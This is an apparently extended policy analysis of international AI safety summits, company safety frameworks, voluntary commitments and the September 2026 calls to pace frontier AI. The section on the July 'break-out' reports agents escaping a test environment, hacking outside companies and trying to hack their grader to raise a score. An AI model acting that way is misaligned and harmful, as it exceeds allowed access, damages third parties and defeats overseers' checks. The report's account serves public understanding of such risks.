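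The argument that the Seoul commitments had an effect rests on the other 13 original signatories, none of which had a comparable framework before the summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI now have one. In September 2024, four months after the summit, only four companies anywhere had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within days of the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the commitments, still had no framework in mid-2026.

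The comparison with DeepSeek and Alibaba is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies that sign a safety commitment are probably more willing to write a policy anyway. Regulation is another possible cause, since the EU's AI Act was already in force and every company that sold models in Europe knew that legal duties were coming. But the Paris summit's deadline probably explains why so many documents appeared in the month of the summit. The European code that spells out what a framework should contain was not final until July 2025, and California passed its law that September, so neither can explain the timing.

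It is harder to show that the commitments changed what companies did with their models. The best example of a threshold affecting a company's behaviour comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security for its research systems and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

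The threshold clearly mattered, since OpenAI accepted delay and expense because of it. But by then the company was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November it announced a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that writes its own thresholds can revise them when a model gets close to them. Because OpenAI had a framework before Seoul, little of the credit for its decision to slow down belongs to the summit.

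### Do promises take the place of law?

Critics of voluntary commitments worry that governments will accept them instead of legislating. Some evidence from Britain supports this worry. In 2024, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*). Britain still has no binding rules for frontier developers.

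In the United States, the 2023 White House commitments were supposed to last only until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. Congress has passed none. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* warned that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Duball concluded from the voluntary accord of September 2026 that the country would stick to self-regulation, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

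Legislators elsewhere used the frameworks as a starting point, which is the best reply to the critics. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers that sign the European code of practice must write a framework, define levels of risk, and proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with mandatory duties. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework with thresholds and safeguards, and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols.

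Europe's rules are stricter than the Seoul text in that they require measurable risk levels, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. A company therefore has to decide how to handle a danger before it appears. The company also sends its framework to the EU's AI Office, so someone outside the company is responsible for reading it.

California's law left out the strictest of the Seoul promises, which was to hold back a model that the developer cannot make safe. The law requires a developer to review its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but it leaves that decision to the company.

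On balance, the objection explains less than its supporters think. EU negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before Seoul, and California enacted its law 16 months after the summit, so the commitments did not prevent either law. In Washington, an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have avoided a law even without the commitments. But they did give it something to announce instead, which is harmful if voters or legislators mistake the announcement for protection.

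California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that writes "we may pause" takes less legal risk than one that writes "we will". Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" in most companies' rules on pausing even before the law took effect. A company with a vague framework would have little to fear from the fines unless the state also set a minimum standard for what a framework must promise.

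## Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva: summits with a wider agenda

France dropped the word "safety" when it named the third summit in the series the AI Action Summit, and India called the fourth the AI Impact Summit. Heads of government and company chiefs still came to both, but the hosts gave most of the programme to investment, access and economic development, and the declarations contained less and less about catastrophe.

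### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-hosted the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The French organisers hoped it would attract investment and make Europe a credible competitor to the United States and China, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The timing seemed good. A month earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made a new model freely available and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 17%, as Hallam (2025) recalled in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

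The summit's main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The statement has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. Alongside the statement, a group of founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects, and participants backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

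The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were also due by the Paris summit. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted these promises, but did not record which companies had kept them.

### Two refusals

The United States did not sign the declaration and declined to explain why, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording, which referred to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

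The closest thing to an official reason is the speech by Vice President Vance (2025), *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and warned other countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments. Near the end he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

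Vance also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. That can happen when a rule costs a start-up as much as it costs Google. The objection is weaker against rules on catastrophic risk, because lawmakers can limit those rules to the largest developers, as California later did. President Macron, closing the summit after Vance had left, agreed that Europe should cut red tape but said that people would reject AI if they could not trust it.

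Britain also refused to sign, but gave its reasons in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

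Downing Street denied that it was following Washington in refusing to sign, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought the refusal risked Britain's reputation on AI safety, while UKAI, a trade body, welcomed it as a chance to keep working closely with American partners.

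Britain's complaint about national security was accurate, since the Paris text has no passage on it. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on governance and hardly more on security. British ministers may have meant what they said in 2025, but Britain made the same decision as the United States both times.

### Anthropic's complaint

In a statement, Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It expected AI systems to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. It wanted the next summit to prioritise three subjects: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, AI's security risks, and the disruption of labour markets. On security, it asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure whether models could assist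 with cyberattacks or weapons, or act dangerously on their own.

These demands are hard to reconcile. China would have little reason to attend a summit on keeping ahead of China, partly by controlling the supply of chips, yet its presence matters most when the subject is severe risks. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The request for enforced transparency is more persuasive because it would have bound Anthropic too.

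### New Delhi, February 2026

About 150 people had attended the first day at Bletchley. India admitted 300,000 to its summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and a senior official in its technology ministry said this was a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Prime Minister Modi posed for photographs with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. President Lula of Brazil and President Parmelin of Switzerland also came. Perrigo (2026) described China as "all but absent" in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

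The New Delhi summit was chaotic. Motorcades closed roads across the city, and some speakers could not reach their panels. The organisers threw an Indian university out of the exhibition for presenting a Chinese robot dog as its own invention.

The New Delhi declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people had expected. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The declaration was the first summit text that the United States, China and Russia all endorsed.

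Leaders had little to do with the wording of the New Delhi declaration. EU officials circulated a draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February. Its passage on security matches the final version word for word, as does most of the rest. The summit added signatures, but nothing anyone said there about the dangers of AI changed the text.

India did better on investment. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The two largest pledges were $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Group by 2035, so most of the pledged money would arrive after that two-year period. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by India's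 Tata group, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru.

### What the company chiefs promised, and what they warned of

The companies' promises were called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories. They agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models, so that governments could study the effects on jobs. They also agreed to test the models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect.

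Both promises are useful, and the second could make models safer, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has hardly tested. But unlike the Seoul commitments, neither would ever require a company to hold back a model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad to see any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

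The company chiefs still talked about severe risks. In Digital Watch's transcript *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He thought that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. He warned that freely available biological models could help people create new pathogens. He also repeated OpenAI's 2023 view that the world may need something like the IAEA, and added that such a body would have to respond quickly.

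Amodei said he worried about autonomous behaviour by AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most mental tasks, might arrive within five years.

Perrigo reported that the three men spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security. They also spoke mostly about India's potential and its programmers' appetite for their products. Still, critics of Bletchley had accused the companies of pushing governments to focus on far-off dangers, and in New Delhi the governments left those dangers out of the summit's text even though the companies raised them. That is hard to reconcile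 with the idea that company chiefs control what a summit puts in writing.

### Washington's position

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in his speech (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He was pleased that the summit series had moved from safety to action and then to impact, though he suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

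Kratsios offered those countries American technology instead. They could run American chips and models on their own soil, keep their data at home and add local products on top. The administration promised financing for this and volunteers from a new Peace Corps branch to help put the systems to use. Kratsios called the result "real AI sovereignty". Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, saw sovereignty differently. He told the summit that every government and hospital needed its own access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", which a foreign supplier could otherwise control.

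Kratsios thinks AI governance must be local because people's needs are local. This makes sense for schools or hiring, where countries can live with different rules. It fails for a pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack, since one country's rules cannot protect it from a model that another country has failed to secure. His claim about developing countries is also doubtful. The obstacle he mentioned to India's access was an American export rule, which no summit had produced and which Trump had repealed.

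Brookings took the American endorsement of the declaration as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. That seems right, but the endorsement committed Washington to very little.

### The three declarations compared

At Bletchley, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". The New Delhi text has a similar sentence, in which deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence does not mention risks, actions to address them or urgency.

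| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm mentioned | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Damage to "information integrity" | None |
| Dangerous uses or failures | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, problems of control | False or misleading information | None |
| What developers should do | Take "a particularly strong responsibility", including through safety tests | Nothing new; the text notes earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
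| Plans for shared knowledge | A network of research on frontier AI safety | A scientific panel at the UN | A voluntary online collection of tools and good practice |
| Further talks on risk | Future "AI Safety Summits" | A UN dialogue on AI governance | None specified |

The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley text, once in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text, which also never uses "safety" but uses "voluntary" ten times. Counting words is a crude test, since a government can drop a word from a declaration while its officials keep testing models, as British and American officials did. But the New Delhi text contains no promise about severe risk to which its signatories could be held.

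The New Delhi text also dropped subjects other than severe risk. The Bletchley text had a passage on fairness, bias and privacy, and the Paris text mentioned human rights, gender equality and consumer protection. The New Delhi text contains none of these, and it treats jobs mainly as a matter of retraining. It does not mention the UN dialogue or use the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", which had reportedly bothered American officials a year earlier. The wording suited Washington, whether or not India chose it for that reason.

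### Why most governments wanted a wider agenda

Most countries have no frontier developer. For them, a summit about whether American and Chinese companies might lose control of their models is about decisions that others make. They want to know whether they can afford AI, whether it works in their languages, and whether they will depend on a foreign supplier. Brookings attributes the change of agenda to their wish to take part, and to their fear that costs, regulations or unsuitable products would exclude them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked how it made welfare a respectable subject.

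A wider agenda can also make room for harms that AI already causes. Paris did this fairly well, with its work on employment and the energy use of data centres, but New Delhi did not. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations", although India has millions of technology workers whom AI coding tools could replace. The critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to spend more time on present harms, but the New Delhi summit mostly promoted AI.

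More countries have also taken part as the agenda has widened. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 58 signed in Paris and 87 endorsed the New Delhi text. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute welcomed India's refusal to treat AI as a race between two powers. A government that attends for the investment will also be present if the discussion turns to danger, and it will already know the people it has to deal with. The Nuclear Security Summits limited their invitations, and resentment among the countries left out made the later work harder.

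But countries sign a text most readily when it requires nothing of them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Perrigo that frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so other countries have no obvious way to force a global conversation. Some have more leverage than this suggests. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU can set conditions for selling AI in its large market, but most of the 87 countries have neither advantage.

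### What the series lost

Companies will sell AI in India without a summit, but they need some pressure, or some assurance about competitors, before they will hold back a profitable model. A summit series that moves from restraining models to promoting sales uses leaders' time where it adds least. A leader's visit can speed up a data-centre deal, but trade ministers arrange such deals every month.

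The change also came at an odd time, because the evidence of danger grew between Bletchley and New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the scientific report at the New Delhi summit.

Brookings thought the New Delhi summit was more of a trade show than a policy conference. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) described how the summits had turned from a forum on safety into a place where governments strike deals with AI companies, most of them American. A prime minister who hopes that a company will open an office or build a data centre that week is badly placed to ask much of it. Sunak had wanted investment too, but at Bletchley the deals were kept separate from the talks.

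Defenders of the wider agenda can say that safety work moved to better places. The government testing institutes kept their international network, and the OECD used the Paris summit to launch a system for developers to report on their safety practices. In New Delhi, panels of specialists discussed the difficulty of testing models that are too capable for existing tests. This work is valuable, but officials and scientists can do it without leaders. A promise to stop, inspect or license a model would have required the leaders, and they did not discuss one in public.

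### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to shape the programme and recruit participants. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can hold preparatory events in the months before.

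Safety is therefore back among the headings, in a limited form. "Use" covers a criminal who asks a model for help with a virus, but it fits less well with a model that escapes control inside the company training it. The organisers announced the framework in August 2026, before the chiefs of the leading companies called for a slowdown. They have said they want it to stay open to new developments, and they have time to add loss of control.

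The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. It allows sponsorship but says that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political results. This rule is sensible, but it does not cover the investments companies can offer the host, which gave them more influence in New Delhi than sponsorship did.

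The Geneva summit will take place sixteen months after the one in New Delhi. If the pace METR measured continues, AI systems will by then be able to complete software tasks sixteen times as long.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It could set an example by asking its own Technology Innovation Institute for the safety framework that the institute promised in Seoul but has not published.

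### Ways to repair the series

The least disruptive change would be to add a separate track on severe risk to the wider summit. Countries with frontier developers or testing institutes could meet the company chiefs for a day to settle one prepared question, such as which incidents a developer must report to foreign governments. Bletchley's second day was a model for this, except that China did not join its testing agreement. Leaders might attend the investment sessions and send deputies to the risk track, but at least a few heads of government would have to take part for it to achieve more than a meeting of officials.

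A permanent secretariat would address a different weakness: each host now chooses its own title, agenda and text, so no one is responsible for following up the promises made at the previous summit. After Seoul, METR and other outside groups worked out which companies had kept their promises. A small staff could publish that list before every summit and show the leaders which companies were missing from it. The United States would probably object to any new body. Hosts could do some of the same work by cooperating with their successors, as G20 presidencies do, and Parmelin has said that Switzerland looks forward to working with the Emirates.

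Leicht's point about leverage supports a smaller membership. Perhaps a dozen governments have a leading developer, a critical part of the chip supply or a market that companies cannot ignore, and they could negotiate in one room. But a summit limited to them would exclude other countries, as Bletchley did. It would also work only if the United States and China both wanted to attend, and in that case they could talk without the others.

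### The United Nations as the broad table

The UN could take over giving every country a voice, which would let the summits narrow their agenda. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the General Assembly committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An advisory board created by António Guterres recommended the panel that year, as Common Dreams notes. The Assembly set up both the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, with mandates limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence each year. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

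The panel overlaps with Bengio's report, which already has two full editions and an established team. The panel's advantage is that all UN members helped create it, so a government in Africa or Latin America has less reason to dismiss its findings as the view of rich countries. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their support for both and asked that the various efforts not duplicate each other.

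A forum with more than 190 members is a poor place to negotiate limits on a handful of companies, and it can do little if the United States, where most of them are based, stays hostile. AFP reported the American rejection on the day Guterres spoke at the New Delhi summit, under the headline *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios named the Dialogue among the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", five months before its first full meeting was due.

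## Dumfries House and the UN Security Council, September 2026

In New Delhi the company chiefs had talked about severe risks, but governments left them out of the declaration. Seven months later, some of those chiefs were asking governments for limits. Company executives met at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September at King Charles's invitation, and three chiefs briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. An incident in July had done much to change the mood.

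### The break-out

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke out of its test environment had hacked at least two outside companies, Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei says the agents also attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them.

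Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks this is little comfort, because the agents' limited abilities, rather than good behaviour, kept the damage small. A more capable swarm that behaved the same way could have caused a catastrophe. He also warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, since other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

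Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. He then suggested on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new abilities.

### A petition from company staff

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the programmer and blogger Willison found 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

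The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might then need more time. They also argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described the request as one for help building tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

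Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the petition. These shares are rough, because Trask took the companies' sizes from LinkedIn and the petition was a day old. Senior researchers had signed more often than other employees. Mowshowitz notes that xAI's staff were conspicuously missing.

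Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought the petition was too soft. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in that way about its risk of collapse. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean either hacking by existing models or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because people with different fears could all support preparing. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction had worked the same way. But a government can also endorse such a text without accepting that the danger is urgent.

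### What Anthropic and OpenAI said they would do

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). Amodei published his essay that weekend. He was worried about the Hugging Face incident and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He wrote that this had begun across the industry and that progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

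Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in Amodei's three-step plan was to admit outside evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. The other two steps depended on others. Developers in democracies would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Those governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic did not promise a particular speed.

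OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had called for laws that set mandatory national safety requirements, common tests, clear incident-reporting rules, and agreed measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He wrote that OpenAI would work with other developers with or without government support, and would argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop, even if those rules slowed its own models.

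Altman added on 13 September that progress would remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". The delay would come from monitoring and from safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He thought the delay was worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down.

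Both men insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, which makes their promises hard to check. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it "otherwise could" go. If OpenAI releases a model in November, the public cannot tell whether the model would have been ready in October. Amodei also warned that progress would still seem fast. The evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence, so giving them access may matter more than the general promise to slow down.

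Mark Zuckerberg was among the technology leaders who argued against a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want the means to slow AI development without wanting to use them yet. Elon Musk joined the call for a slowdown in September, although none of his staff at xAI had signed the petition.

### Private talks at Dumfries House

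On 17 September King Charles met Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, at Dumfries House, the headquarters of the King's charity. An adviser to the Pope also attended, according to *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the talks.

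The King called AI's development, including its pace, "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He wanted the guests to consider the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and asked whether people needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". His warning about the wrong hands covers misuse but not the incident at OpenAI, where the company was using its own technology and no one had told the agents to attack.

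Huang, who had criticised the call for a slowdown, spoke after the King. He said each company should hold back any product that was not safe enough and "keep engineering", as companies had always done, Chan reported. This is reasonable advice about products, but holding back a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test inside the company. Developers also have to control models they have not released, which is one reason to have evaluators observe training.

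The Ditchley Foundation continued the discussions confidentially through the autumn. On 4 December it published ten Dumfries House Principles, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation wrote that it aimed to offer values and limits by which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

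According to the ten principles summarised in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), AI is an essential engine of human progress and must serve people and the environment. Caution at the frontier is common sense, and power over the technology should be accountable. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. It can and should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

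Huang and Amodei disagreed about whether to slow down, but both their companies helped write a text that recommends caution. They could do so because the principle does not define caution, which lets Huang say that Nvidia has always been careful and Amodei say that care now requires a slower pace. The companies' promises in Seoul were more demanding, since they included withholding a model that the developer could not make safe.

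News reports also differ on which duty the text gives humans. Constantin and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describe a duty to remain accountable or responsible for the most serious decisions, which matches the Ditchley Foundation's summary. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes a duty to remain in control at all times. The difference matters because a court could hold OpenAI's managers accountable for agents they had failed to control. Accountability gives managers a reason to keep control but does not guarantee that they can.

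John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said that to put the principles into practice, companies would have to be clear about who is accountable at each stage, from design to shutdown, keep testing and monitoring systems as they change, and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said that safety should set "the pace of progress", but he did not announce any change to OpenAI's plans.

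### Public speeches at the Security Council

France convened the Security Council meeting on 23 September. Altman and Amodei spoke, as did Clément Delangue of Hugging Face over a faulty video link. Ministers heard from the head of the company whose agents had escaped and the head of a company those agents had attacked.

Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman asked for international standards, prompt and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. Neither wanted one company or country to hold all the power.

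Amodei's request on biological weapons best suited the Council. Governments wrote the Biological Weapons Convention before a private company's software could help an amateur make such a weapon. Verifying what a model can do would be useful, even though the convention would still lack inspectors.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were right to say disaster prevention "cannot be left to them". He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set a deadline for the plan on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement at their summit in Manchester in November 2027.

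Britain will set the G20's agenda, and the group includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and the American position in New York was as firm as it had been in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were not a reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected global regulation of AI and was not going to "stifle growth". The chiefs were also asking for safeguards in the Security Council, where their own government could veto any binding resolution.

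China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". The warning about a clique could apply to Amodei's plan, which begins with coordination among companies in democracies and turns to countries like China only afterwards. Fu wanted governments to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. These give a small country some protection if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But developers cannot withdraw such models after releasing them, as a roundtable at Bletchley had noted, so China's proposal would make parts of Amodei's plan harder to carry out.

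American and Chinese officials disagreed about whose technology other countries should use, but neither side offered the Council limits on its own developers. Two days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a warning line of the kind Altman had requested. American officials had already been planning it, so Altman's speech probably did not cause the agreement.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and called for international regulation. Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, warned that hesitation today could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". The speeches did not change the American position, but they put it on record beside the companies' requests.

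| | Dumfries House, 17 September | Security Council, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | King Charles III | France |
| Main participants | Company executives, Britain's AI minister | Ministers and ambassadors, three company chiefs |
| Form | Opening speeches, then confidential talks | Public speeches |
| Disagreements that outsiders could see | Huang's opposition to a slowdown | American opposition to new global structures; China's opposition to technology blocs |
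| Result | Ten non-binding principles in December | A public record of positions |

### A declaration, a joint statement and a list of demands

On 21 September, two days before the Security Council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. That day, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". António Guterres then called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. By 28 September, heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

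Neither Finland nor Norway has a frontier developer. Their leadership shows that concern about control extends beyond the countries where companies train the models, and it gives Britain some likely supporters for its G20 plan. But such countries give up little by saying that humans must stay in control, and saying so doesn't settle who should slow down, when, or on whose orders.

Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the week's speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted every country to act immediately on four demands:

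- **Licences.** A company would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before developing it, and again before releasing it.
- **Liability.** Companies would be liable for the harm their systems cause, and executives could face criminal charges if it was significant.
- **A halt to the most dangerous abilities.** Aguirre singled out recursive self-improvement.
- **Exclusion from markets.** Countries would shut out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

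Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, responded to the heads of state by calling for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

Licensing before development would cover incidents like the one in July, which rules on releases would miss. But a company cannot truthfully guarantee that a frontier model is safe while the science of testing is so weak. A regulator would have to accept something less, such as a strong safety case, or refuse every licence. Blanket refusal would amount to a ban, though some people at the institute might be content with that.

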